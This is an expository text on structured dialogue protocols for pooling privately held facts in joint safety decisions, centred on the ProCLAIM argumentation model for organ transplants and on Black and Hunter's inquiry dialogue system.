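# Eliciting Privately Held Information in Joint Safety Decisions

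## Safety facts that only some participants hold

Safety decisions often fall to a group whose members know different things. These members may be people or software agents, which are programs that act for a person or an institution. A structured dialogue is a discussion that follows a protocol, a set of rules for who may say what and when, and for how the discussion ends. Computer scientists, economists, psychologists and medical researchers have studied whether such rules bring out the relevant facts and how the group's resulting decision compares with the one a single well-informed person would make.

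*Agents Deliberating Over Action Proposals Using the ProCLAIM Model*, by Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues, describes a possible lung transplant in which the donor and the patient are at different hospitals. The donor's doctors know that the donor had HIV, which alone makes the lung look unusable because it would give the patient a severe infection. The patient's doctors know that he already has HIV, which by itself has no bearing on whether the lung is usable. Together, the two facts seem to remove the objection, since the transplant cannot give him an infection he already has. But when donor and recipient both have HIV, the transplant can cause a superinfection (a second strain on top of the first), so infection is still a reason against using the lung.

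Private information is a fact that only some participants know before the discussion, such as the HIV status of each hospital's own patient. Shared information is a fact that every participant knows beforehand, in this example that a lung is available and someone needs it. The pooled decision is the one a competent reasoner would reach with all the participants' information.

If someone at either hospital knows about superinfection, the pooled decision in this case is to refuse the lung, at least until someone can address that danger. The donor's doctors would also have refused it, but for a worse reason. If the discussion had stopped once both HIV results were disclosed, the group would have approved the operation. Disclosing some of the facts can therefore leave a group further from the pooled decision than disclosing none.

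The pooled decision is a standard for judging the discussion, but it can still be wrong. If a laboratory mixed up two samples, a reasoner who holds everything the doctors believe makes the same mistake they do. The pooled decision also changes as treatments improve. Hepatitis C once presented a case much like the HIV one, but Aslam, Grossi and colleagues (2020), in *Utilization of hepatitis C virus−infected organ donors in cardiothoracic transplantation*, report that successful treatments have let heart and lung teams reconsider infected donors. A leaflet for patients, Royal Papworth Hospital's *Transplantation of lungs from hepatitis C positive organ donors*, describes studies, mainly American, in which treatment cured every recipient and the lungs did as well as lungs from uninfected donors. The same test results should therefore lead to a different decision now than before those drugs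 existed, provided that one of the doctors knows about the drugs.

Tolchinsky and colleagues wrote at a time when the doctors at the donor's hospital alone decided whether to offer an organ or discard it. They objected that viability depends on the donor, the recipient and the treatment the recipient will get, as well as the organ itself, so the donor's hospital could discard an organ that the recipient's doctors would have had good grounds to accept.

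### From a private fact to a joint decision

Several things have to go right before a private fact can affect what the group does.

A participant who holds a safety fact must notice that it matters, which can be hard because its relevance can depend on what other people have said. Tolchinsky and colleagues give the example of an organ donor who had streptococcus viridans endocarditis, a bacterial infection of the heart. The infection counts against using the organ, but giving the recipient penicillin removes the danger. If the recipient is allergic to penicillin, his doctors have no reason to mention the allergy until somebody proposes the drug, and they won't mention it if the proposal never reaches them.

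The person who knows the fact must also realise that the others do not. A doctor who assumes everyone has read the file will not mention what it contains.

The holder of a safety fact must also be willing to state it. For example, a hospital that badly wants an organ for its patient has a reason to keep quiet about a complication.

When one participant shares a safety fact, the others must also take it in. *A Generative Framework for Argumentation-Based Inquiry Dialogues* (Black, 2006) cites a review of nineteen studies of clinical guidelines, which concluded that publishing and mailing out guidelines was unlikely, on its own, to change what health professionals do. Those studies concern printed guidance, not meetings, but telling people something in a meeting is presumably also unlikely, on its own, to make them act on it.

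Finally, the group has to use the facts correctly. Black points out that individual doctors may decide wrongly even with all the relevant information, and there is no obvious reason a committee would be exempt.

Disclosure means stating a private fact so that the whole group has it, and it depends on every step up to the others taking the fact in. Integration means using the disclosed facts correctly in the decision. Small chances of failure at each step add up quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose noticing, realising, being willing and being heard each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another. One private fact then reaches the group with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the decision needs two such facts, the probability that both reach the group is about 0.43. If integration also succeeds 90% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 39% of the time.

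Most of these failures look alike from outside because nobody mentions the fact, but their remedies differ. A list of standard questions may help a doctor who has not realized that an allergy matters, but it may do little when the doctor has realized this and would rather not say so.

Why not have everyone hand over everything at the start? Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, raise this question about their own work and give two answers. Privacy may forbid it, as it often does in medicine, and the participants' stores of knowledge may be so large that sending them costs too much. They see their dialogue as a joint directed search, in which the agents share only what could bear on the topic. (Handing over everything would also leave the job of noticing undone. The receiver would have to do it, with a much bigger pile.)

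Black describes a small case of selective sharing. A general practitioner sees a patient with breast symptoms and must choose between an urgent referral, a normal referral and treating the patient herself. The doctor's software agent holds the patient's record, and a central agent holds the official referral guideline. The two agents exchange only the relevant parts of the record and guideline, and return a recommendation with reasons while the patient is still in the room. The central agent's private information is a rule rather than an observation, but the same steps apply.

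### A unanimous vote for the wrong option

Voting is a quick way to combine what people think, and before disclosure it can go badly wrong. Suppose three clinicians must judge whether an operation is safe, starting from even odds. All three know the same two reassuring facts. Each also knows one worrying fact that the other two do not. Let every reassuring fact multiply the odds of "safe" by 3 and every worrying fact divide them by 3, with the facts independent of one another given the true answer. Each clinician then works out

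1 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 3,

which is odds of three to one, or a 75% chance that the operation is safe. If they vote for whatever seems more likely (too lax a rule for real surgery, but it keeps the sums small), the result is three to nil in favour. A reasoner who holds all five facts works out

1 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 = 1/3,

or a 25% chance.

Each clinician reasoned correctly from what she knew, but the two reassuring facts influenced all three votes, while each worrying fact influenced only one. Averaging the three probabilities gives 75% again. Adding a fourth clinician with a worrying fact of her own makes the vote four to nil but lowers the pooled probability of safety to 10%, so in this set-up a larger majority goes with a more dangerous operation.

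In a hidden profile task, the information that all participants share favours a wrong option, and they can identify the right one only by pooling what each of them knows. Psychologists use these tasks to test whether discussion brings out the private facts in groups of people, and other researchers now do the same with groups of language models.

*A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) reaches the same conclusion by studying argument. The best option for a group can look second-best to every member, because showing that it is best takes more information than any one of them has. The paper argues that this matters for protocols, because designers of software agents commonly let an agent put forward only what it can support with an acceptable argument of its own. Under that rule, none of the three clinicians could propose calling off the operation, because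 none of them alone has a good enough case for it. A protocol for hidden profiles therefore has to let people raise options, or at least worries, that they cannot yet defend.

### Inquiry, deliberation and persuasion

Much of the theory starts from a classification of dialogues that the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. They sort dialogues by the starting situation, the participants' shared goal, and each participant's own goal. Black sets out five of their types as follows, leaving out the quarrel, which substitutes for a physical fight.

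| Type | Situation at the start | Common goal | What each participant wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | More knowledge, and agreement on it | To find a proof or destroy one |
| Deliberation | Something needs doing | A decision | To influence the outcome |
| Persuasion | Points of view conflict | An end to the conflict | To persuade the other side |
| Negotiation | Interests conflict, but the parties need each other | A deal | The best terms for oneself |
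| Information-seeking | One participant lacks knowledge | Spreading knowledge and revealing positions | To gain, pass on, show or hide what one knows |

A joint safety decision usually mixes inquiry and deliberation. In an inquiry dialogue, participants combine their partial knowledge to settle a question of fact, such as whether a donor lung would give the patient a severe infection. In a deliberation dialogue, they decide what to do, such as whether to transplant the lung. Hitchcock and colleagues point out that goals and preferences are proper grounds for choosing an action but not for establishing a fact. It is therefore a mistake to argue that the infection risk must be low because the patient badly needs the lung.

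Persuasion is easy to mistake for deliberation because participants can use the same kinds of statement in both. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* illustrates this with three colleagues at a conference who need somewhere to eat. In the persuasion version, Harry argues for the Thai restaurant. The others object that it is far enough away to need a taxi, he replies that even with the fare it costs no more than the Italian one, and they give in. In the deliberation version, the same people, with the same views, first list the options without committing to any. They then choose the Italian restaurant because it is closer.

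The two dialogues differ partly in which facts come out. In the deliberation, Jane mentions early on that the Italian restaurant is fairly close. In the persuasion, nobody mentions where it is, because they are discussing Harry's proposal and the objections to it. The dialogues are invented, so they are not evidence of how real colleagues behave, but they show how a discussion can leave out a decisive fact without anyone hiding it. The same may happen in a transplant meeting that opens with a senior surgeon's recommendation. The participants may not even agree on whether they are deliberating or persuading each other.

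Hitchcock and colleagues say that a discussion is a negotiation, rather than a deliberation, to the extent that participants are unwilling to share information or preferences. This usage is reasonable, but it puts the secretive hospital outside the theory. Results about deliberation in this sense apply to participants who are willing to share, and whether a particular group is willing has to be established separately.

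### Kinds of guarantee

Researchers have proved several different things about protocols, and a protocol can have one of these properties without the others.

Termination means that the dialogue always ends, though it does not guarantee a good answer. In *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments*, Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka derive this from the assumptions that each agent has a finite store of facts and rules and that no agent may repeat an assertion. The agents therefore eventually either answer the question or run out of relevant things to say.

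Soundness and completeness compare the dialogue with the pooled decision. Write K₁, …, Kₙ for what each of n participants knows, and K for the union of all of it. A protocol is sound if it reaches only conclusions that K supports:

if the dialogue concludes c, then K supports c.

It is complete if it reaches every conclusion on its question that K supports:

if K supports c, then the dialogue concludes c.

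Black and Hunter use this standard, a single agent holding the beliefs of both participants, because they had medicine in mind and wanted the appropriate outcome every time. Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka apply it to groups of any size. They also allow four answers to a question such as whether it is safe to travel to a place: true, false, unknown and inconsistent. Allowing all four seems right for safety questions, because a group that pools all its information may still not know the answer, or may find that its sources contradict one another.

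Soundness is harder to achieve when new facts can overturn old conclusions. In the HIV case, "the transplant is safe" follows from the two test results but no longer follows once someone mentions superinfection. A sound protocol must therefore bring out the objections to a conclusion as well as the support for it. Soundness does not guarantee that the group will reach a conclusion, since a protocol that leaves every discussion undecided never leads to a false one.

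The pooled information can be incomplete even when everyone is helpful. Black and Hunter describe an earlier inquiry protocol in which participants exchange finished arguments but cannot build one together. If one hospital knows that the donor has a condition, and the other knows that this condition is dangerous for patients on a particular drug, neither has a complete argument to offer, so the danger goes unmentioned. Even when the pooled information is complete, it may be false, or it may lack the most important fact because nobody in the group knows it.

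The proof by Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka also assumes that the agents do not withhold information. In an incentive-compatible protocol, no participant gains by withholding or misreporting information, given how the others behave. The hospital that wants the lung would then gain nothing by staying silent about the allergy. However, a participant with every reason to speak may still not notice that the fact matters, and the group may not understand it.

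A statistical bound on error is a promise about frequency. In its simplest form it says that

Pr(the group's decision differs from the pooled decision) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number such as 0.05 and the probability runs over some stated population of cases. Unlike soundness, it tolerates mistakes as long as they are rare. It leaves open which cases go wrong, so a group could keep within a bound of 5% and still make all its mistakes on the patients with unusual infections.

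## A mediated argument protocol for safety-critical actions

ProCLAIM is a protocol for deciding whether a proposed action is safe when different people or software agents hold the relevant facts. *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions* (Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues, 2012) develops it from earlier work, including a 2007 conference paper by Tolchinsky and colleagues that presented the HIV and penicillin cases. In the transplant setting, one agent represents the doctors at the donor's hospital and another represents the doctors at the patient's hospital. The two agents argue about whether the transplant would cause harm.

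A third agent, the mediator, runs the discussion. It tells the participants which kinds of argument they can make at each point and decides whether each argument they submit is relevant enough to accept. At the end, it evaluates the accepted arguments and reports whether the group should go ahead.

### What the mediator works from

The mediator's main tool is a repository of argument schemes, which are templates for common patterns of reasoning, with slots for the facts of the case. One template might read "the donor has condition X, which will cause effect Y in the patient, and Y is harmful". Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are standard questions for challenging an argument of that form. A doctor who disagrees with an argument therefore gets a short list of possible objections, each with its own template to fill in. The templates also let a person and a program, or two programs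 from different makers, take part in the same discussion.

The second source is guideline knowledge, here meaning the criteria that transplant organisations publish for accepting organs. The mediator checks each argument against these criteria to keep spurious arguments from affecting the decision. Tolchinsky and colleagues note that the criteria change quickly and that the more advanced transplant units depart from them. A mediator that accepted only arguments already in the guidelines would reject the ones these units most want to make. The hepatitis C drugs, for example, would have been missing from the guidelines for a while. ProCLAIM therefore lets participants argue for a decision that breaks a guideline, and the mediator can accept their case as an exception.

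Grounds for an exception can come from past cases. The mediator keeps records of earlier transplants, including the arguments people gave at the time, and uses them to judge how strong a new argument is. It can also raise arguments that mattered in similar cases but that nobody has made yet.

The remaining source concerns who endorses an argument. In the 2007 paper's example, the mediator may treat a hospital's arguments as stronger if the hospital has successfully transplanted organs it had claimed were viable.

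The evidence behind this is lopsided, although the idea seems sensible. If the patient's hospital argues for a lung and the group accepts it, everyone finds out how the patient did, but nobody learns whether the donor's hospital was right to object to a lung that the group discarded. A hospital therefore has much more chance to build a record of good judgement by arguing for transplants than by arguing against them. The store of past cases also lacks this information about discarded lungs.

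### How a discussion runs

A ProCLAIM discussion has three stages. In the opening stage, the participants join to discuss a proposed action. In the deliberation stage, they submit arguments for and against it, and after each argument the mediator tells them which replies are available. Deliberation ends when every participant has declared that it has no more moves, or when time runs out. In the resolution stage, the mediator weighs the accepted arguments and gives its assessment.

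Requiring every participant to declare that they have nothing to add is a safeguard, since no one can close the discussion while another still has something to say. But the mediator cannot tell from this declaration whether a participant looked for relevant information. A doctor with nothing to add may have searched the patient's file, or may simply not have thought of anything.

A time limit is hard to avoid because a donated lung does not keep for long. The limit makes the order of the arguments matter. The proposal stands if time runs out before an objection is made, but an objection made just before the deadline stands because nobody has had time to answer it.

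### Six schemes for arguing about harm

The schemes are based on a general pattern for arguing about action, developed by Katie Atkinson and colleagues: in the present circumstances we should do this, because it will bring about new circumstances, which will achieve a goal, which serves some value. Tolchinsky and colleagues drop the value because everyone in their setting shares the same one, the patient's quality of life. The cost of the operation, for example, plays no part. They also replace the goal with a negative goal, an outcome to avoid, such as severe infection, cancer or failure of the transplanted organ.

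An argument then has five parts:

⟨context, new facts, action, effect, negative goal⟩

The context is the set of facts that nobody disputes. An argument against the action includes a negative goal, while an argument for it has "nil" in the last position, meaning no bad outcome will follow. The 2007 paper defines six basic schemes of this kind.

| Scheme | What the argument claims | Critical question it answers | Example |
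|---|---|---|---|
| AS1 | The action is appropriate, given the minimum facts needed to propose it | None, since it opens the discussion | A lung is available and a patient may need it |
| AS2 | A further fact makes the action harmful | Is there a contraindication (a reason against the action)? | The donor smoked, so the lung may fail |
| AS3 | Another fact means that the harmful effect will not occur | Will the circumstances really produce that effect? | The donor had no chronic lung disease |
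| AS4 | The effect will occur, but another fact makes it harmless | Will the effect really be harmful? | The patient already has HIV |
| AS5 | An additional action will prevent the effect | Can anything prevent it? | Give the patient penicillin |
| AS6 | Something in the reply itself leads to a new harm | Will the newly introduced factor have side effects? | HIV in both donor and patient leads to superinfection |

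The sixth scheme is easy to overlook because it applies to the replies, not to the original proposal. Whenever somebody defends the transplant with a new fact or an extra treatment, the mediator can ask whether the defence itself introduces a danger. In the HIV case, somebody could answer by raising the superinfection.

The penicillin allergy also counts against a reply, but the 2007 paper puts it under AS2. The allergy is a new fact about the patient, which somebody has to look up in the file. The superinfection follows from facts that the group already has, and raising it requires somebody with medical knowledge that the others lack.

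These questions help most with getting participants to notice that something they know is relevant. Once somebody proposes penicillin, the mediator asks about side effects, which gives the patient's doctors a reason to think about how he reacts to drugs. But if the question is as general as "will this have side effects?", a doctor still has to connect it to what they know about the patient. They are much less likely to miss the connection if the question is more specific, such as "is the patient allergic to penicillin?", but the mediator can ask that only if whoever built the repository thought to include it.

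The team developed both general and transplant-specific schemes. *Argument schemes and critical questions*, by Tolchinsky Landsmann and Cortés García, lists many schemes specific to transplants. According to the 2007 paper, the schemes in an earlier transplant repository were somewhat ad hoc, which made it hard to move ProCLAIM to other fields. The six general schemes were meant as a common starting point from which specialists in each field would build their own.

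The 2007 paper also sketches two additions for cases where people speak too imprecisely. A participant can challenge another to be more specific about an effect or a harm, and a seventh scheme, AS7, lets a participant answer an objection by stating the fact behind it more precisely. For example, cancer in the donor is generally a reason against using an organ, but a participant could reply that this donor's cancer was not systemic (it had not spread through the body) and that a non-systemic cancer would not pass to the patient.

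### When a fact counts as relevant

The general schemes restrict which facts an argument can add. Let C be the context, N the set of new facts, and Γ (gamma) the background knowledge that the participants reason with. Tolchinsky and colleagues call N "consistently relevant" to C if it meets two conditions:

for every fact n in N, C ⊬Γ n

C ∪ N ⊬Γ ⊥

The sign ⊬Γ means "does not imply, given the background knowledge", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Each new fact must be something the group could not already work out, and the new facts must not contradict what the group has accepted. If there is no background knowledge, the conditions mean that neither n nor its negation is already in the context.

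Under this definition, each line of argument must end, provided that nobody can propose a treatment already in the plan. Nobody can repeat a fact already in the context, and each defence of the action must add a new fact or a new treatment. With 10 possible facts and 3 possible treatments, for example, one line can contain at most 13 defences, and so at most 28 arguments: the proposal, 13 defences, and 14 objections (one before each defence and one after the last).

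These two conditions are a weak test of relevance, though. The patient's favourite colour passes both, because it is new information and contradicts nothing. The rest of the protocol has to exclude it. The argument must name an effect and a harm that the colour would lead to, and the mediator must find the connection credible.

Under the second condition, once the donor's smoking history is in the context, a doctor who believes the records are mistaken cannot add "the donor never smoked", because that contradicts an accepted fact. The six basic schemes let participants dispute what the smoking will lead to, but not whether he smoked.

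### The lung case as a tree

The lung example has three arguments. (The medicine in it is the authors' illustration and not current guidance on donor lungs.) The proposal, P, says that a donor's lung is available for a patient who may need it, so the transplant should go ahead:

P = ⟨{lung available, possible recipient}, ∅, {transplant}, ∅, nil⟩

The donor's hospital objects that the donor smoked, which could lead to rejection of the lung. Call this objection O:

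O = ⟨{lung available, possible recipient}, {donor smoked}, {transplant}, {rejection}, graft failure⟩

The patient's hospital replies that the donor did not have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease common among smokers, so the feared effect will not follow. Call this reply R:

R = ⟨{lung available, possible recipient, donor smoked}, {no chronic lung disease}, {transplant}, ∅, nil⟩

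In the argument tree, P is the root, O is a child of P, and R is a child of O. Any other objection to the proposal would start a separate branch.

O attacks P, but P does not attack O, because P rests on a presumption that there is no contraindication and O is the claim that there is one. O and R attack each other because the two hospitals disagree on a medical question, whether smoking without lung disease is a reason to refuse the lung.

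The mediator decides which arguments win using a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The theory depends only on which arguments defeat which, not on their content. When two arguments attack each other, only the stronger one defeats the other, and if neither is stronger, each defeats the other. O's attack on P succeeds regardless of strength, because P's only defence is a presumption.

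Dung's theory offers several ways to pick the winners, and the most cautious is called grounded semantics. Start by accepting every argument that nothing defeats. Next, accept every argument whose defeaters are all defeated by arguments already accepted. Repeat this until nothing changes. In symbols, for any set S of arguments, let

F(S) = {X : every argument that defeats X is defeated by some member of S}.

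The accepted arguments are the set that the sequence ∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)), … settles on. It is known as the grounded extension.

If the mediator prefers the reply, nothing defeats R, so F(∅) = {R}. R defeats O, the only argument that defeats P, so the next step gives {R, P} and the transplant goes ahead. If the mediator prefers the objection, nothing defeats O, so F(∅) = {O}. P and R stay out because no accepted argument defeats O. If the mediator prefers neither, every argument has a defeater, so F(∅) = ∅ and the process stops with nothing accepted.

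| Preference between objection and reply | Accepted arguments | Status of the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is stronger | Reply, proposal | Accepted |
| The objection is stronger | Objection | Rejected |
| Neither is stronger | None | Undecided |

The 2007 paper deems the action appropriate only if the opening argument wins, so it treats an undecided proposal as rejected. An open disagreement between the hospitals therefore leads to refusal. This rule is cautious, unlike the rule for silence, which favors going ahead.

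The three outcomes come from the same three arguments, so the preference between O and R decides the case. In the example, the guidelines say that a history of smoking is enough to refuse a lung, while some qualified doctors disagree when the donor has no lung disease. The mediator's sources could easily conflict. The guidelines would favour the objection, a run of successful transplants from smokers would favour the reply, and the good reputation of the patient's hospital might too. The 2007 paper gives no formula for combining these sources, so somebody has to judge which argument is preferred before the logic can give an exact result.

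The HIV case has one more step, because the superinfection argument is a counter-reply to the reply that the patient already has HIV. Nothing defeats the counter-reply, so the mediator accepts it. The counter-reply defeats the reply, which restores the original objection, and the argument for the transplant fails. This is the right result for this case, but the accepted arguments include the claim that the lung would give the patient HIV, which he already has. A doctor who read the accepted arguments as an explanation would have to notice that this claim no longer makes sense.

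A more serious limit is that arguments of this kind do not accumulate. A hypothetical lung might have ten problems, each with an independent 10% chance of making the transplant fail. If someone answers each objection by saying that the problem is unlikely to cause failure, and the mediator prefers the answer every time, the transplant goes ahead. Yet the chance that it fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A competent reasoner with the same facts would refuse. Tolchinsky and colleagues mention another approach, by Trevor Bench-Capon and Henry Prakken, that deals with accrual, the way several reasons can count for more together than singly. They set it aside because its aims differ from theirs. This limit hardly matters when a decision depends on one clear contraindication, but many safety decisions depend on an accumulation of moderate risks.

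### Asking for facts that nobody has stated

The six basic schemes do not include a way to say "we don't know". Suppose everyone knows that the donor smoked, but nobody has checked whether he had lung disease. The patient's doctors cannot honestly claim that he had none, so they cannot answer the objection that he smoked, and the group refuses the lung. Suppose instead that nobody has checked whether he smoked. Nobody objects, and the group accepts the lung. The group is missing one fact in each case, but it reaches opposite decisions because the first fact would have supported the transplant and the second would have counted against it.

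In 2007 the team listed some of this as future work. They wanted participants to be able to question whether a stated fact was true, such as whether the donor really had a history of smoking. The 2012 paper also covers missing facts, uncertain facts and requests for evidence. This part of the protocol matters most for private information, because it concerns facts nobody has yet put forward.

When a fact is missing, it is useful to ask for it. In the lung case, the patient's doctors know that their reply depends on whether the donor had chronic lung disease, but only the donor's doctors can look that up. Without a question, the donor's doctors might have the answer on file and never realize that it bears on the decision. If they don't know either, both hospitals at least learn which test or record they need before they decide.

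Such a question can bring out a fact for or against the transplant. If the answer is that the donor did have lung disease, the patient's hospital has weakened its own case by asking. A hospital that only wants the right decision won't mind, but one that badly wants the lung might avoid asking, or might go ahead without an answer.

Uncertain facts are harder to represent. A doctor may think it likely, but not certain, that a donor's old infection has cleared. Grounded semantics cannot express "likely", because it either accepts an argument or does not. The doubt can affect the result only by making the argument weaker than its rival. A 45% chance that the infection persists and a 5% chance could therefore lead to the same decision, if the mediator prefers the same argument in both cases. Treating the doubtful fact as a reason for another test avoids some of this problem when there is time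 for the test.

Requests for evidence let participants question stated facts that they doubt. Under the relevance rule, a doctor could not contradict the smoking history once it was in the context. Now she can ask where it came from, and the donor's hospital might find that a relative had confused the donor with his brother. These requests can also help catch a mistake that both sides would otherwise share. However, they take time, and somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

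Something has to prompt each of these moves. A participant can ask for evidence only about a fact that has come up, and can ask for a missing fact only after seeing that it could matter. If the donor had a rare infection that no guideline, past case or person in the discussion connects with transplants, nobody will ask about it.

### Does the process bring out everything?

Tolchinsky and colleagues wrote in 2007 that ProCLAIM's specialised schemes make it possible to build a system in which "all the relevant factors can be elicited" from the participants. The 2012 paper similarly claims that the process elicits all the information needed.

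The claim has some merit. The critical questions for each argument identify the ways to attack it. If the repository contains every line of reasoning that could matter, then there is a specific point in the discussion where somebody can raise any fact that could change the decision. Free conversation has no comparable structure, so a doctor worried about drug interactions may never find the right moment to say so, especially if a senior colleague is speaking.

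The participants can put a fact forward, but no theorem shows that they will, and a small example shows that they may not. Suppose the donor has a condition that makes the lung unsafe, and the repository contains a scheme for exactly that condition. The donor's doctors have the condition on file but do not notice that it matters. The patient's hospital proposes the transplant, the mediator asks whether there is a contraindication, and both hospitals declare that they have no more moves. Every participant has followed the rules. Because nobody has objected, the mediator accepts the proposal, although a reasoner with both files would have refused it.

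In the terms of the previous section, the protocol is not sound, because it can lead the group to conclude that a transplant is safe when the pooled information would show that it isn't. It is also not complete. For example, if the organ is a smoker's lung and the donor's doctors don't mention that he had no lung disease, the group may refuse it even though the pooled information would have justified accepting it. Some inquiry dialogues, such as those in Black (2006), have been proved complete, but the proofs rely on rules about what the agents must put forward.

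The claim holds for ProCLAIM only under several demanding assumptions. The participants must share the goal of protecting the patient, and none of them can be malicious. They must agree on the facts in the context, or at least be able to settle doubts about them with evidence. The repository must cover every relevant line of reasoning. Anyone who holds a fact that fits an open question must recognise that it does and submit it before time runs out.

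The assumption about the repository is perhaps the most demanding in practice. Tolchinsky and colleagues describe it as encoding all the lines of reasoning that participants should pursue, but someone has to write it, and the only way to find a gap may be a case that goes wrong. A medical team could reasonably hope to list the common infections and drug reactions. It could not list the dangers that nobody has discovered yet. (A fully informed reasoner in the group would not know about those either, so they don't count against the protocol by the standard of the pooled decision. Dangers that one participant knows about and the authors of the repository did not think of do count.)

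The assumption of shared goals fails if the patient's hospital gains by getting the lung. The hospital may then strategically withhold information about a complication, and a critical question gives it no reason to disclose that information.

### What happens when nobody speaks

The opening argument rests on the presumption that the action is safe. Its slots for new facts and effects are empty and its negative goal is nil, so it amounts to the claim that there is a lung, a possible recipient and nothing wrong. Tolchinsky and colleagues state explicitly that an action is appropriate by default, and that whoever opposes it has to show that it has an undesirable side effect. If nobody objects, nothing defeats the opening argument, so grounded semantics accepts it at the first step and the mediator recommends the transplant.

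So silence favours the operation, while a disagreement that nobody can settle favours refusal. In both cases the group lacks good grounds for thinking the transplant is safe, but the mediator can see this only when there is a disagreement.

If the protocol instead presumed that every transplant was unsafe, the patient's hospital would have to rule out each possible danger, which could take too long for an organ that does not keep. Discarding a good lung also harms the patient who goes on waiting. The protocol is meant to reduce the number of organs that hospitals throw away, and a presumption in favour of use suits that aim. It is less suitable if the main worry is that one hospital will fail to mention a fact it knows.

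In the hypothetical figures from the previous section, a private fact had about a 66% chance of reaching the group. If one such fact is the only reason against a transplant, and the mediator accepts the objection whenever someone raises it, the group approves an unsafe operation in the remaining 34% of cases. With two such facts, either enough to stop the operation, the figure falls to about 12% if each reaches the group independently. The presumption is therefore most dangerous when the only reason against acting is a fact that one person holds.

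The mediator can partly make up for participants' silence by raising arguments from the guidelines or past cases that no participant has raised. If it independently caught half of the contraindications that the participants missed, the 34% would fall to about 17%.

On its own, the mediator is good at supplying medical knowledge that the participants lack, but much less good at supplying facts about the donor or the patient. For those facts, it can only prompt someone who has access to them. The guidelines contain rules, such as the rule that a history of smoking counts against a lung, but they don't contain this donor's history. If only the donor's hospital knows that he smoked and it hasn't said so, the mediator has no fact to apply the rule to. The mediator also finds similar past cases by comparing the facts it has, so it may well find the wrong ones if the most important fact is missing.

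Designers could change the presumption and keep the rest of the protocol. In the example, the opening argument requires only an available lung and a possible recipient. Designers could require more facts before anyone can propose a transplant, such as the results of the standard infection tests and a list of the patient's allergies. Or they could replace the single declaration of "no more moves" with an answer of yes, no or don't know to each critical question. A doctor who says "no" to a question about allergies has probably looked, or at least has made a statement that others can check. Both changes would slow the discussion down and miss any danger that isn't on the list, and people who answer long lists of questions tend to start ticking boxes.

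### Prototypes and worked examples

The transplant work began as an extension to CARREL, a system of software agents for organising transplants. In a report on that extension, Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues say they believe that letting agents argue over whether an organ is viable could increase the supply of organs. A prototype for the transplant setting followed. A prototype can show that software can run the exchange and that the schemes can express cases like the lung example, but not that doctors would submit the facts they hold, or that a hospital using the system would discard fewer good organs without accepting more bad ones.

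The same team then applied ProCLAIM to another safety problem, industrial wastewater discharge. A factory may want to release waste into a sewer that leads to a treatment plant, and the plant's operators must decide whether they can handle it. Aulinas, Tolchinsky Landsmann and colleagues, in *Argumentation-based framework for industrial wastewater discharges management*, point out that special circumstances may justify accepting a discharge above the official limit or refusing one that complies with it. They use an example to show how experts could argue over a discharge and adapt the decision to the particular waste and plant.

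The problem has the same structure as the lung case, since the factory knows what it is releasing and the plant knows its own condition that day. But the protocol's assumption that everybody shares one goal is harder to defend here than for two hospitals trying to help a patient, because a factory usually wants to get rid of its waste. Montse Aulinas's doctoral thesis, *Management of industrial wastewater discharges in river basins through agents'argumentation* (2009), recognises that the agents have different interests and goals. It includes some real examples and several prototypes that can reason and deliberate. The prototypes use a logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, and a programming language in which the programmer states rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

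The wastewater work is good evidence that the approach can be moved from medicine to another field. It is much weaker evidence about disclosure, because whoever writes a worked example already knows every fact and decides when each agent states it. The example doesn't test the hard part, which is getting a busy operator to realise that something in a logbook matters to somebody else.

Researchers have continued to use argument schemes in medicine. *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support* (Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Sanjay Modgil from the ProCLAIM team, shows how such schemes can support clinicians choosing a treatment. But no later trial appears to have tested ProCLAIM itself with transplant doctors or treatment-plant operators.

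Such a trial could use the files of past transplants instead of real patients. Researchers could split each file between two teams of doctors, have some pairs of teams use the mediator and others talk on the phone, and give the whole file to a separate panel. They could then count how many private facts each pair revealed and how often its decision matched the panel's.

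## Proofs about participants who share facts and arguments

ProCLAIM gives a doctor a place to mention a relevant fact, but no rule requires the doctor to mention it. Black and Hunter's inquiry system has such a rule, which lets them prove that participants share the relevant facts. They define the system for two cooperative software agents, though they think it would extend easily to more.

Each agent has a finite set of beliefs. A belief is either a fact, such as "the patient is pregnant", or a rule, such as "if the patient is pregnant, she should not have a mammogram". Any belief can be wrong, so each one has a preference level, where 1 is the most trusted. A belief from an established guideline might get a better level than one from a small trial.

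An argument is a minimal consistent set of beliefs that leads to a conclusion, and is only as strong as its least trusted belief. One argument defeats another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or an intermediate step, and is at least as trusted as the part it contradicts.

### Three moves and a rule for choosing among them

An agent has three moves: it can open an inquiry, assert an argument, or close, which means it has nothing to add for now. When an agent asserts an argument, the beliefs in it go onto a public record, and the other agent can use them in its own arguments. An inquiry ends only when both agents close one after the other and every smaller inquiry inside it has already ended.

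There are two kinds of inquiry. In an argument inquiry, the agents look for arguments that use a particular rule. Opening an inquiry into the rule

α₁ ∧ … ∧ αₙ → β

creates a store of open questions, {α₁, …, αₙ, β}. The agents can then assert arguments for anything in the store, or open a further inquiry into another rule that leads to something in it.

In a warrant inquiry, the agents find out whether an argument survives the objections to it. The first argument anyone asserts for the topic becomes the root of a tree like the one for the smoker's lung, in which each argument's children are the arguments that defeat it. An argument stands if it has no children or all its children fall, and otherwise it falls.

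Earlier inquiry systems only defined which moves were legal. Black and Hunter add what they call the exhaustive strategy, which picks exactly one move:

1. If the agent can build an argument that it may legally assert, it asserts it.
2. If not, but it holds a rule that it may legally open an inquiry into, it does so.
3. Otherwise it closes.

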